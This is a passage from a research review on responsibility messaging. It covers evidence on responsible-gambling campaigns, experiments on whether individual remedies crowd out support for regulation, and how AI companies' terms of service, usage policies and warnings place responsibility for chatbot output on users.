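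The new message doubled the rate of stopping, but this was only about 7 more stops per 1,000 long sessions. Players continued in more than 98% of the sessions where they saw it. Auer and Griffiths convert the difference to 0.42 standard deviations, which is not far below the average that Bjørseth and colleagues report. The comparison was not randomized, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Still, the pop-ups almost certainly caused players to stop, because sessions ended much more often at exactly 1,000 games than just before or after.

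The most recent large trial had similarly modest results. *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025), run for the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, tested messages on a mock gambling site with 4,532 British gamblers. Some saw messages that used a rollercoaster analogy to make safety tools seem normal for everyone. Participants said which protective steps, such as setting a deposit limit, they were likely to take, and these messages raised the average share from 21.1% to 24.5%. But the messages had a significant effect only on people who showed no sign of gambling harm. People at risk were already more willing to take such steps, and no message made them significantly more willing.

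Between 14% and 17% of people who saw a message left the site without choosing a game, compared with about 8% of those who saw none. This is encouraging, but the money was hypothetical and nobody had come to the site to gamble. Those who chose a game staked about as much with a message as without one. Bokobza and colleagues treat the stated intentions as an upper limit on what people would actually do.

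### Machines as a cause of harm

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the product contributes a great deal to gambling harm. If the harm came almost entirely from the character of gamblers, weak messages would not count in favor of regulating products. Browne, Delfabbro and colleagues (2023), in *Unambiguous evidence that over half of gambling problems in Australia*, used a large composite population study to estimate how much each form of gambling contributes to the country's gambling problems. They attribute more than half to electronic gambling machines.

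Calling evidence of this kind "unambiguous" overstates it, because people who already struggle to control their gambling may choose machines, which would make the machines look more harmful than they are. *Electronic gaming machine accessibility and gambling problems* (Russell, Browne and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by comparing places instead of people. Western Australia allows gambling machines only in a casino, while other states also allow them in pubs or clubs. Western Australia has fewer gambling problems, and less frequent use of machines accounted for the vast majority of the difference. There was little sign that its residents had developed problems with other forms of gambling instead.

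Western Australia may still differ from other states in ways the researchers did not measure. The comparison is also better evidence for limiting access than for redesigning machines. The state's machines have different features from those elsewhere, but playing them was about as strongly linked to gambling problems, so Russell and colleagues credit the restricted access rather than the features. The experiment with a 60-second gap is more direct evidence about design, although it tested only one feature in a short session.

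Likewise, evidence that an AI product causes harm does not show which change would reduce it. An age check could prevent more or less harm than a new conversational style, and a company or regulator would have to test both.

### What the industry said about its campaign

The poor results of "When the fun stops, stop" raise the question of what its creators wanted it to do. In *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (2021) analyzed the campaign's advertisements, websites and interviews, and submissions to the British government. Four large betting companies (William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power) founded the Senet Group in 2014, by the group's own account in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising. The group had an independent chair but was funded by the industry. An advertising agency that also worked for gambling companies created the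 group's campaign. The word "fun" was larger than "stop" in the artwork, even after the group adjusted the sizes in 2015.

The group variously described the campaign's slogan as a reminder to stop gambling once it was no longer enjoyable, a way to explain the risks, and a way to encourage people to calm down. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues found no mention in the campaign of known harms such as suicide or homelessness, or of some products being riskier than others. In a 2015 radio interview, the group's chair described talking to people who had lost their homes in order to learn whether the industry had caused this. The chair had concluded that it had not, and that some people were simply much more vulnerable.

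The best evidence of intent is a letter that the group sent to the government in 2016, during a review of gambling machines. In it, the group offered its members' voluntary commitments as "proof that non-statutory solutions" could work better, faster and at lower cost. Besides running a campaign that focused on individuals, the group told officials that voluntary action by the industry was a reason to rely less on law.

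The critics' theory predicts this, but a company that sincerely believed in self-regulation could have written the same letter. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues say they cannot comment on the motives behind the group's framing or on how effective it was. The group's treatment of evidence is harder to defend. It said the campaign had helped over a third of regular gamblers to control their gambling, but it based this on surveys that asked people about their own awareness and behavior. In 2018, the UK's advertising regulator rejected a claim that the campaign reduced harm, and the group kept making claims about its success. An organization that mainly wanted to reduce harm would have had good reason to commission a proper trial.

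### Whom gamblers blame

Many gamblers describe harm much as the industry does. For *Gamblers’ perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm*, Marko, Thomas and colleagues (2022) asked 363 regular gamblers in Australia to write about what causes gambling harm and how to prevent it. The researchers deliberately avoided mentioning responsibility, but most participants raised it and placed it on the individual. Many used phrases familiar from campaigns, such as "set limits" and "know when to stop". Some blamed greed or stupidity. A smaller number wanted the government to restrict machines, for example with a daily limit that would apply in every venue.

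People who have been badly hurt by gambling are more divided. Marko, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of responsible gambling framing on people with lived experience*, interviewed 15 people harmed by their own gambling and six harmed by a relative's. Many of the gamblers blamed themselves and felt ashamed, and some hid their gambling because they feared being judged. But participants also criticized the industry for promoting addictive products, and often thought it hypocritical for the same companies to preach personal responsibility.

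One of them, a 69-year-old woman, had signed up for a self-exclusion scheme, but a venue let her in several times anyway. When she complained, the staff told her it was still her responsibility not to come. The scheme exists because some people cannot rely on their own self-control, yet the venue used her lack of it to excuse its failure to keep her out.

Self-blame may also worsen harm. According to *Structural gaps in referral and treatment pathways for gambling-related harm*, a 2026 systematic review, self-blame can reinforce stigma and discourage people from seeking help, particularly if they see treatment as an admission of personal failure.

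The strongest criticism of gambling machines comes from people who campaign about them. For *From problem people to addictive products*, Miller, Thomas and Robinson (2018) interviewed 26 people who had experienced problems with the machines and now worked in advocacy or peer support. The interviewees said that manufacturers design the machines to be addictive, and they wanted public debate to focus on the product. They can describe from experience what the machines do to a player. But advocates have often studied the arguments against the industry, so their views are a poor guide to what most harmed gamblers think.

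Marko and colleagues suspect that gamblers learned to blame themselves from years of slogans. They may be right, but the phrases that gamblers share with the slogans don't show which came first. "Know when to stop" is also ordinary advice about drinking and eating, and an advertising agency would naturally choose words that people already use. Someone who lost their house gambling may also feel guilty without having noticed the slogans.

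### Experiments on blame

*Three Contrasting Accounts of Electronic Gambling Machine Related Harm* (Myles, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether a message can cause people to blame gamblers for harm. The participants were 906 adults in two Australian states. One group read a press release from an invented gambling lobby, which presented harm as rare and mainly a matter of individual responsibility. Another read an article about how manufacturers design machines to prolong play and make some losses feel like wins. A third read about gambling and the brain, and a fourth read nothing, for comparison. All four groups then rated who should be held responsible for harm from the machines.

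| Share who agreed that this party should be held responsible | No article | Industry press release | Article on machine design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual gambler | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Machine designers | 77% | 73% | 88% |
| Venue owners | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Government | 78% | 73% | 89% |

The press release had little effect. Blame for designers and the government fell slightly, as critics would expect, but the falls could be due to chance. The press release could hardly have increased blame for gamblers, since 89% of people who read nothing already held them responsible. Those people had also been exposed to responsible gambling messages for years, so the experiment measured the effect of one more message, not the combined effect of them all.

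The article on machine design raised blame for designers by 11 percentage points without reducing blame for gamblers, which counts against the idea that people treat blame as a fixed total. The result also suggests that responsibility messages, such as slogans about self-control, could protect an industry in another way, by leaving out what its designers have done. People blamed the designers more once they learned this.

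Some public health bodies are now trying to supply this information. *‘Odds Are: They Win’* (Mills, Grimes and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign in Greater Manchester that used trams, coffee shops and social media to draw attention to harmful products and the industry's methods. The campaign reached an estimated 1.4 million people, but Mills and colleagues acknowledge that it still needed rigorous evaluation.

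Bokobza and colleagues also measured blame in their 2025 trial. Between 55% and 57% of participants in every group, including the one that saw no message, agreed that people who experience gambling harm are responsible for their situation. But this is a weak test of "gamble responsibly", because one of the messages gave information about support and the other two were meant to reduce stigma.

There is even less evidence that the messages weakened regulation. The trials measured bets, intentions and opinions, and the interviews recorded what gamblers believe. The analysis of the Senet Group's campaign covers what the group told the government, but not what officials would have done without the campaign. The group's case for voluntary action may have delayed the cut in the maximum stake on betting machines, but did not prevent it.

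## Experiments on whether individual remedies weaken support for regulation

Researchers can test the effect of an individual remedy by offering it to some people and not to others, a comparison that isn't possible for the Senet Group's letter and British gambling policy. They then see whether those who get the offer become less willing to support a system remedy, such as a tax or a ban. They call such a fall in support crowding out. Most of the experiments concern climate change, where the system remedy is typically a carbon tax.

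### A carbon tax beside a cheaper policy

Chater and Loewenstein base their worry about individual remedies partly on six experiments that Loewenstein published with two other researchers in 2019. In the first, 201 people recruited online read about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and about a green-energy default, under which households get renewable electricity unless they opt out. They then imagined being policymakers. Half, chosen at random, could introduce the tax or do nothing, and the rest could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither.

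When the tax was the only option, 70.3% of participants introduced it. When the default was also available, 55.0% introduced the tax, either alone or with the default, even though they could choose both.

The researchers repeated the experiment with about 400 new participants and gave about 400 others a version stressing that the tax would make heating and transport more expensive. In a further experiment, they tested whether people simply dislike introducing two policies at once. Some participants could combine the tax with the green-energy default, and others with an unrelated default that enrolled workers in a pension plan.

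| Experiment | Support for the tax when it was the only option | Support when a default was also available |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3% | 55.0% |
| Replication | 71.9% | 63.4% |
| Tax described as more costly | 45.5% | 37.7% |
| Default for the same problem (green energy) | 45.1% | 26.0% |
| Default for another problem (pensions) | 43.7% | 44.3% |

The gap in the replication was little more than half the original one and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The gap with the costlier tax was not statistically significant either. But the pension default did not reduce support for the tax, as it would have if people merely disliked doing two things at once. This is good evidence that crowding out is real in this setting.

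The effect also appeared among experts. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy, some judged the climate policies and others judged pension policies. Support for the carbon tax was 76% when people decided on the tax first and 59% when they decided on the default first. The corresponding drop in support for expanding social security, from 64% to 54%, narrowly missed statistical significance.

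Chater and Loewenstein overstate the results when they write that the studies they reviewed all show large and highly significant effects. Several of the comparisons were not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled their climate experiments, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to moderate.

### Why information about the default restored support

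The last of the six experiments tested whether better information could prevent crowding out. Support for the tax was 70% among people who judged it first and 60% among people who judged the default first. It was 72% in a third group, who also judged the default first but read that it would have little effect on total emissions because most emissions come from other sources. Support for the default hardly changed.

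This suggests that an individual remedy weakens support for regulation when people believe the remedy is enough. Participants in the first experiment had rated the default and the tax as about equally effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. If this explanation is right, governments can keep a small remedy without losing support for a larger one, as long as they are honest about how little the small one achieves. It would also mean that the Senet Group's claims of success harm regulation more than its slogan does.

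A false belief about the default may be only part of the explanation. The information that restored support included a fact about where emissions come from, which is itself an argument for a broad tax. Support also rose to 73% in a group that learned nothing new about the default but read that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, so people may also have been looking for a way to avoid an expensive policy. Both explanations could be true, because someone who does not want to pay has a reason to overrate the cheap alternative.

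### Conflicting results from later studies

*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) argues that individual remedies also compete with systemic remedies for attention. In two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people, on climate change, retirement savings and public health, some participants learned about policies aimed at individual behavior, such as awareness campaigns, and others about systemic policies, such as taxes. Those who had learned about individual policies were more likely to propose policies of that kind and to hold individuals rather than organizations responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to donate to a charity that educates individuals rather than one that seeks systemic reform.

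The effect appeared in donations as well as survey answers. But the comparison group had just read about taxes and mandates, and part of the difference may come from those examples drawing attention to systems. The experiments also measured proposals, responsibility and donations, and a change in these doesn't necessarily mean less support for regulation, because someone can become more interested in awareness campaigns without opposing a tax.

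Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, ran two experiments on whether seeing individual climate measures weakens support for systemic policies. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated the effectiveness of ten measures, which were either eight individual and two systemic, two individual and eight systemic, or five of each. In the second, 624 Australian adults rated eight energy measures that were either all individual or all systemic, or took a science quiz instead. The mix of measures had no significant effect on support for systemic policies, on how much responsibility people assigned to the government, or on whether they thought major social and economic change was necessary.

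A small sample is unlikely to explain these results. The average effect in the carbon tax experiments was 0.3 standard deviations. If the three groups of Australian adults were about the same size, the second experiment had roughly an 85% chance of detecting a difference that large between two of them.

One finding suggested crowding out. Australian adults who said they encountered more individual measures in daily life supported climate policy slightly less. But this is only a correlation, and the same people were less likely to think individual measures could replace systemic ones.

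Ghasemi and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement with the 2023 experiments. Participants in those experiments had to propose policies before they assigned responsibility, which may have led them to copy the examples they had just read. Americans may also be more inclined than Australians or Iranians to see the two approaches as rivals.

The studies also differ in whether participants could feel that someone had dealt with the problem. In the first carbon tax experiment, everyone read about the default, but support was lower only among those who could introduce it. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate a list, which gave them no such chance. They also cite an experiment in which completing a checklist of energy-saving actions made Japanese participants less supportive of higher carbon taxes. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022)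 reports a similar effect in agriculture, where respondents thought about adopting cheap ways to cut emissions before giving their views on national policy. A sense of progress would explain most of these results, though not the 2023 ones, where just reading about policies changed people's answers.

### Can individual action raise support for reform?

Zhao and Chen (2023), in *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions*, argue that individual remedies can and do increase support for systemic reform, and that systemic reforms can fail without such remedies.

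The evidence for an increase is weaker than the title suggests. Zhao and Chen cite a study of England's charge for plastic bags, which changed shoppers' behavior and increased support for other charges on plastic waste. Chater and Loewenstein point out in reply that a compulsory charge is itself a system remedy. Zhao and Chen also cite a meta-analysis that found no systematic tendency for one green behavior to discourage others, and little or no tendency to encourage them. The meta-analysis concerns people's own conduct more than their support for laws.

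A better example is an experiment by Sparkman, Attari and Weber, which Zhao and Chen cite and Ghasemi and colleagues describe. Recalling past environmental actions at first reduced people's support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared, and even reversed, when they reflected on how those actions fitted their values. So the same behavior can lead a person to think "I have done my part" or "I am someone who cares about this", and how a campaign describes the behavior may affect which of these they think.

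Chater and Loewenstein accept that individual measures sometimes increase support for larger ones, and say the carbon tax experiments were a response to claims that individual measures never crowd out larger ones. Sunstein, who has worked in the White House, says he never saw this happen there. Chater and Loewenstein reply that other senior policymakers have told them of cases. Both sets of recollections are weak evidence, since a policymaker can rarely know whether a reform would have passed if the individual measure had not been available.

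### How much a frame can do

A message that changes opinion in an experiment may have less effect in public debate, where people also hear from the other side. A meta-analysis of 138 framing experiments, which test how the presentation of an issue changes people's responses, found smaller effects where frames compete. In most of the crowding-out experiments, nobody argued against the individual remedy. When the carbon tax researchers explained how little the default would achieve, the crowding-out effect disappeared.

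Research on alcohol and tobacco also suggests that wording has a limited effect on support for regulation. In *Message framing to inform cancer prevention pricing interventions*, Lee, Cristello and colleagues (2021) showed each of 1,850 British and American adults one of 36 messages supporting higher prices for alcohol, tobacco or sugary products. It made no difference whether the message proposed a tax, a minimum price or an end to discounts. Arguments about children and cancer affected some outcomes, but people consistently supported action on tobacco most, then alcohol, then sugary products.

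Every message in this experiment argued for regulation, so it did not test a message like "drink responsibly". The team had drafted a message that combined personal and community responsibility, but did not include it in the main experiment. The gambling industry press release that Myles and colleagues tested is closer to a "drink responsibly" message, and it had little effect on whom people held responsible.

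### Promises by companies

The carbon tax experiments offered people a government policy, whereas AI warnings come from companies. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can avoid regulation by restraining themselves. Voters, environmental activists and government officials read about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

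This is the best experimental support for the strategy in the Senet Group's letter. The programs' influence on officials and activists is especially relevant because these people follow an issue closely and have more power over regulation than an average voter.

But the companies in these experiments promised to change their own conduct. The nearest equivalent in AI is a set of voluntary safety commitments, not a notice telling users to check answers. The result also complicates the theory that companies avoid regulation by blaming their customers. A company may weaken the demand for regulation just as well by accepting responsibility, if it offers modest changes that people think are enough.

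### What carries over to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI company's warning or usage policy makes people less supportive of regulating AI. Polls measure current preferences, not whether such messages change them. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards, and 8% chose no regulation, with users solely responsible for illegal activity. In Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries who evaluated AI policies with varying features generally preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies.

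So placing responsibility on users is unpopular when a survey openly presents it as a substitute for regulation. But regulation can lose some support and still be popular. In the first experiment, a majority backed the carbon tax even when the default was available. The question about users also concerned illegal activity, so it is weak evidence about people like Nora, who rely on a wrong answer.

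The survey also found that support for banning local data centers was 57% when the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety requirements. This difference probably isn't crowding out, because respondents had to choose one option or the other. Someone who preferred regulated data centers to a ban, and a ban to unregulated ones, would have switched answers without liking the ban any less. In the carbon tax experiments, people could choose both policies, so the fall in support there is stronger evidence of crowding out.

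AI companies may also reassure people less than a neutral description of a green-energy default does. In Verasight's 2026 poll *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of US adults said the regulations AI companies propose for their own industry are designed primarily to benefit the companies, while 9% said they are designed primarily to protect the public. Such distrust might limit the crowding out of support for regulation, though Malhotra and colleagues found that even activists responded to voluntary programs.

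The carbon tax results apply only loosely to a notice under a text box warning that a chatbot makes mistakes. A green-energy default would cut emissions even if nobody paid attention to it, and a politician who introduced it could claim to have acted. A company that posts such a notice does not claim to solve anything, and admitting the fault could even increase demand for regulation. A "sole risk" clause is even less likely to change public opinion, since few people read it.

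Another difference is that a carbon tax raises voters' own bills, while safety standards for chatbots would first cost the companies. Voters therefore have less reason to look for a cheaper alternative to regulation, which should make crowding out weaker for AI. However, the gap in support was no larger when the researchers stressed how much the tax would cost.

The results apply better when someone offers a warning as a policy. A legislature might require chatbots to display a notice instead of requiring companies to test them for dangerous advice, or a company might tell lawmakers that warnings and user education already protect the public. Either would give people a cheap remedy that they could mistake for a sufficient one. The last carbon tax experiment suggests responding by publishing how many users check an answer after seeing the notice.

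## What AI companies' terms, usage policies and warnings say

The companies behind the best-known chatbots tell users to check answers and try to limit what they would pay if an answer caused harm. They do this mainly in their terms of service. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that consumers skip such documents because they are long and confusing. The clauses therefore matter mainly when a dispute arises.

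### What individual users agree to

OpenAI's terms for individuals took effect on January 1, 2026. The text had not changed by October, according to *OpenAI Terms of Use* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from October 8, 2025. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now called SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026), which date from October 27, 2026.

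Character.AI last updated its terms on August 27, 2025, according to Terms.Law (2026). The Character.AI details below come largely from ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* and related entries. Both websites analyze contracts partly by machine, so these details are less certain than the others.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users should do with answers | Evaluate them before using or sharing them | Confirm them independently before relying on them | Evaluate them and do their own thorough research | Treat them as fiction, not advice |
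| Most the company would pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater | $100 |
| Must individuals cover the company's costs if someone else sues? | No, only businesses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum age | 13 | 18 | 13 | 13 or 16 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI also supply their services "as is" and disclaim any warranty that the services are accurate or fit for a particular purpose. SpaceXSI does not guarantee that it will correct defects.

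The caps on what the companies must pay are small compared with the harm a bad answer can do. Nora, the user in the invented canning case, lost $50,000. If she had paid $20 a month for a year, OpenAI's terms would limit her claim to $240 and Anthropic's would limit it to $120. If a court enforced either cap, whether she bore 20% or 50% of the fault would make little difference to the amount she recovered.

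SpaceXSI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence. That exception could help someone like Nora, because the company in her case knew about the mistake and released the model anyway. Anthropic excludes liability even for foreseeable damages, as far as the law allows.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, can make a user pay for harm to a third person. Suppose Nora gave a jar of beans to a neighbor, who fell ill and sued the chatbot's maker. Under terms like Anthropic's, Nora would have to pay the company's legal fees and any damages. ConductAtlas reads Character.AI's indemnity as covering claims over a death. OpenAI asks only businesses for an indemnity, so a company can evidently run a very popular chatbot without requiring one from individuals.

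Age limits also place responsibility on users and their families. OpenAI and SpaceXSI require teenagers to have a parent's permission, and SpaceXSI makes the parent responsible for everything the teenager does with the service. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists Character.AI's minimum age as 13, while Hwb, a Welsh government education site, lists it as 16. The difference may reflect regional rules. A minimum age does little unless the company checks ages, and ConductAtlas notes that Character.AI has faced legal and regulatory scrutiny for enforcing its limits poorly.

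### Responsibilities that users may be unable to meet

Pandit and colleagues examined the terms for Google's Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat, as they applied to consumers in the European Union in November 2025. None of the six companies promised accuracy or clearly described the features a customer would get. All six made users responsible for ensuring that outputs complied with the company's rules, but none explained how. Five explicitly offered their services "as is". Google did not, but it also disclaimed warranties.

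Meta also leaves checking to the user, according to *You can now use Meta AI on Instagram and Facebook*, an undated article.

Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot meet these responsibilities because they can change only the prompt, while the output also depends on the model and on instructions that the company adds to each conversation. This argument is convincing when a user loses an account because the model produced something forbidden, but less so for accuracy, since a user can often check an answer, or decide not to act on it, without controlling how the model wrote it.

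Their summary, that the terms make users "solely responsible" for outputs, is also stronger than the wording of OpenAI's current US consumer terms, which make users "responsible for Content". OpenAI reserves the stronger phrase for companies, in its *Business Terms*, which make customers "solely responsible" for using outputs and for evaluating their accuracy.

### Banned uses

Many of the bans in usage policies and terms protect other people from the user. OpenAI and SpaceXSI have the same broad ban on harmful activity. OpenAI also forbids users from bypassing its safety measures or passing off output as human work. Anthropic sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, and its consumer terms forbid relying on Claude to buy or sell securities.

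OpenAI prohibits any use of ChatGPT's output about a person that might seriously affect that person, legally or otherwise, and its examples include medical decisions. OpenAI probably meant decisions that one person makes about another, such as a landlord rejecting a tenant. Read literally, though, the ban could also cover a patient who describes a symptom to ChatGPT and then decides not to see a doctor. Many ordinary users may therefore be breaking the rule, which would let OpenAI point to a breach after many kinds of injury.

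The length of a company's list of banned uses is weak evidence of how it divides responsibility, because removing a ban doesn't make the company responsible for that use. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, a post on a small policy-tracking site, reports that Meta cut the prohibited activities in its global AI terms from 14 to 8. The six it removed followed the language of the EU's AI Act, and one concerned predictive policing based on profiling. Meta may simply have been tidying up text written for European law.

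### Notices on the screen

Warnings inside a product are shorter than the terms and require less of users. The usual notice that the AI can make mistakes sometimes includes advice to check important information. It does not mention a $100 liability cap or an indemnity, so someone who reads only the notice will not learn who would pay for a serious mistake.

Character.AI tells users that its characters' replies are fictional, but this notice gives them nothing to check. The same disclaimer accompanied a summer-themed chat feature that ConductAtlas' *Character.AI — Character.ai Terms of Service* (2026) recorded in July. The disclaimer makes sense for a story but is less helpful to someone who asks a character posing as a doctor about a real illness. Character.AI addresses this in its terms by denying that the chatbot is a professional. The company could also change the product to stop characters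 from claiming to be doctors, which would work even for users who ignored the notice.

### Owning the output and having to check it

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analyzed 14 documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The companies typically give users any rights the companies hold in the generated code, but make users responsible for whether the code is correct, safe and legal. GitHub, for example, requires users of its Copilot tool to ensure that suggestions do not infringe anyone's rights.

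Although people usually answer for what they own, ownership is not the best reason to hold programmers responsible for AI-generated code. They did not write the code, and their ownership of it is limited. OpenAI transfers its rights in output only "if any" exist, and it forbids customers to use output to develop competing models. A better reason to ask programmers to check the code is that many of them can read and test it before they release it.

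The coding companies differ more over who pays when something goes wrong. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains require users to cover certain claims against the companies. OpenAI instead protects some enterprise customers against claims over output, unless they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This divides responsibility more reasonably than a general duty to be careful, because the customer has a specific task and the company owes something specific in return. OpenAI doesn't offer this protection to consumers, who have no bargaining power.

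Checking becomes harder when a product acts on its own, because an agent may send an email before the user can proofread it. Treude points out that the terms treat an AI agent's behavior as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did without supervision. Anthropic makes users responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf, and in the same part of the contract it warns that actions may not "operate as you intended". SpaceXSI says Grok may deal with financial institutions for a user, and accepts no responsibility for those dealings.

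SpaceXSI also makes consumers solely responsible for "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place", which is a developer's job. A person who asks Grok for a recipe has no way to test the model. SpaceXSI seems to recognize this elsewhere in the same contract, where it describes its own safeguards for minors.

### One paragraph, coded sentence by sentence

Researchers can check the claim that a contract "puts everything on the user" more easily if they classify each of its sentences. OpenAI's paragraph on accuracy, with the list that follows it, is a good test case. Under a strict rule, a sentence assigns a duty only if someone could break that duty.

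| Sentence, in paraphrase | Who has a duty |
|---|---|
| AI is a rapidly evolving field. | Nobody |
| OpenAI is constantly working to make its services more accurate and safe. | Nobody |
| Because machine learning is probabilistic, output may be inaccurate. | Nobody |
| Output may not always be accurate. | Nobody |
| Users should not rely on output as their only source of facts or in place of professional advice. | User |
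| Users must evaluate output before using or sharing it. | User |
| Users must not use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material impact on that person. | User |
| Output may be incomplete, incorrect or offensive, and does not represent OpenAI's views. | Nobody |
| A mention of another company's product does not imply an endorsement. | Nobody |

Three of the nine sentences assign a duty to the user, and none assigns one to the company. The second sentence is debatable because it says OpenAI is "constantly working" on accuracy. A more generous coder might count that as a duty for the company, but a customer could hardly prove that the work had stopped.

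The third sentence attributes errors to the nature of machine learning. It leaves out the company's choices, such as how much testing to do and which known errors to fix before release, and those choices mattered most in Nora's case.

Elsewhere in the contract, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before changing the terms in ways that seriously disadvantage users, and a refund of prepaid services if it shuts a service down. These duties concern the running of the account and do not commit OpenAI to a particular level of accuracy or a particular safeguard. The contract therefore fits the claim that companies make users responsible for checking outputs and bearing the risk.

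Sentence counts are a crude measure, because a sentence like "you must evaluate Output" matters far more than a remark about endorsements. Coders also disagree about what the terms say. In the study by Pandit and colleagues, two people independently answered 59 questions about each of six services, and their answers differed in 86 cases, or about a quarter. Usually one had recorded something that the other had not. The two differed on 2 answers for Mistral, which puts its terms on a single page, and on 24 for Microsoft, whose terms cover many products across several documents. Researchers can miss a clause even when they are looking for it, so ordinary users will too.

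### Boilerplate and new duties

Much of the language in AI companies' terms is older than chatbots. Pandit and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Loos and Luzak, which found that the terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter limited the companies' liability and let them change the service unilaterally. Loos and Luzak thought such terms were unlikely to pass the EU's test of fairness. ConductAtlas notes that Netflix also supplies its service "as is". A lawyer could produce most of an AI company's disclaimers by copying standard clauses from another online service, so the disclaimers are poor evidence that the company set out to blame its users.

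Users' duty to evaluate the product's output is harder to dismiss as boilerplate. The maker of a word processor can reasonably hold users responsible for their documents because they wrote them, but AI companies apply the same rule to text that their own models generated. Tax software is perhaps a closer comparison, since people rely on its results, and some makers promise to pay penalties caused by the program's calculation errors.

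A statistic from ConductAtlas is too broad to show how common this duty is. *User Must Not Solely Rely on Output Accuracy* places OpenAI's clause in a category found on 282 of 352 platforms. That category contains more than 4,200 other clauses, or roughly 15 for each platform that has any, so it must include a lot besides warnings about inaccurate output. For a similar clause in Anthropic's terms, ConductAtlas offers comparisons from the retailer Target and the healthcare company Teladoc, both of which concern only links to other people's websites.

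Pandit and colleagues cite a study of 13 AI providers by Edwards and colleagues, who think AI companies are presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts. The comparison is poor, because a social network's users write the posts, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's model. But the comparison can still shape how a company responds to a scandal. When people used Grok to produce sexual images of children, the social network X, where Grok is available, repeated that users were responsible for what Grok generated. Those users were to blame, but Grok's ability to produce the images also depended partly on how its developer had trained and restricted it.

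Local law also affects what a company puts in its terms. In its terms for European consumers, SpaceXSI accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses and for losses resulting from its own breach, and acknowledges a legal guarantee covering the service. American users of the same chatbot get neither. The technology is no more predictable in Europe, so unpredictability cannot be the only reason for the American disclaimers.

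### What developers say about their own work

AI companies accept far more responsibility in their technical documents. A system card, or model card, describes how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. A safety framework sets out how the developer will handle severe risks. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) compared these documents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with the companies' websites and terms, and with their chatbots' answers to five questions about users' rights and welfare.

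OpenAI's documents covered false answers, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reported how well the model handled health questions. Google described tests for child safety and harmful content. xAI's risk management framework concentrated on large-scale harms and gave little detail about protecting individual users. DeepSeek described its training methods at length but did not mention users' rights.

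Anthropic goes further in one respect, by describing a problem that it has to solve itself. *Claude's new constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, explains how its Claude models should behave and why. It tells the models to give priority to appropriate human oversight because they may be mistaken or have flawed values, which a user can't fix.

The chatbots' answers also placed more responsibility on developers than the terms do. According to GPT-5's answer, moral and legal responsibilities belong to the people and organizations that design, deploy and regulate AI systems, not to the systems themselves. Grok 4's answer divided responsibility among developers, deployers and users. This is weak evidence of company policy because, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge, chatbots are not a reliable source on their makers' practices. For example, GPT-4o's answer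 was that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, but OpenAI's terms allow it unless users opt out.

The terms and the technical documents mostly do not contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of responsibility. The terms cover compensation and the user's part in preventing harm, and their likely readers are lawyers and courts. A system card covers the developer's part in preventing harm, and its readers are mainly researchers, regulators and journalists. A company can in good faith test its model for dangerous advice and also tell customers to check the model's answers, just as a carmaker can run crash tests and tell drivers to wear seat belts.

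Health advice is an exception because the documents conflict. OpenAI measures how well its models answer health questions, and it sells a version of ChatGPT to healthcare organizations. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, clinicians who use that version should always verify its information and exercise their own professional judgment. That is reasonable to ask of a doctor. But OpenAI clearly expects people to ask medical questions, so it is odd that its consumer terms, read literally, forbid acting on the answers.

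The terms and the technical documents also differ in legal force. OpenAI states in its consumer terms that they contain "the entire agreement" between the company and the user, apart from terms for particular services. The contract therefore requires customers to evaluate output, but does not commit OpenAI to the tests it describes in its system cards. Regulators may still hold a company to its public statements, and Pandit and colleagues note that EU consumer law takes marketing into account. But a user would find it hard to rely on the technical documents, which Aaronson and Moreno found were not connected to the terms. None of the four companies they studied named a person accountable for responsible AI.

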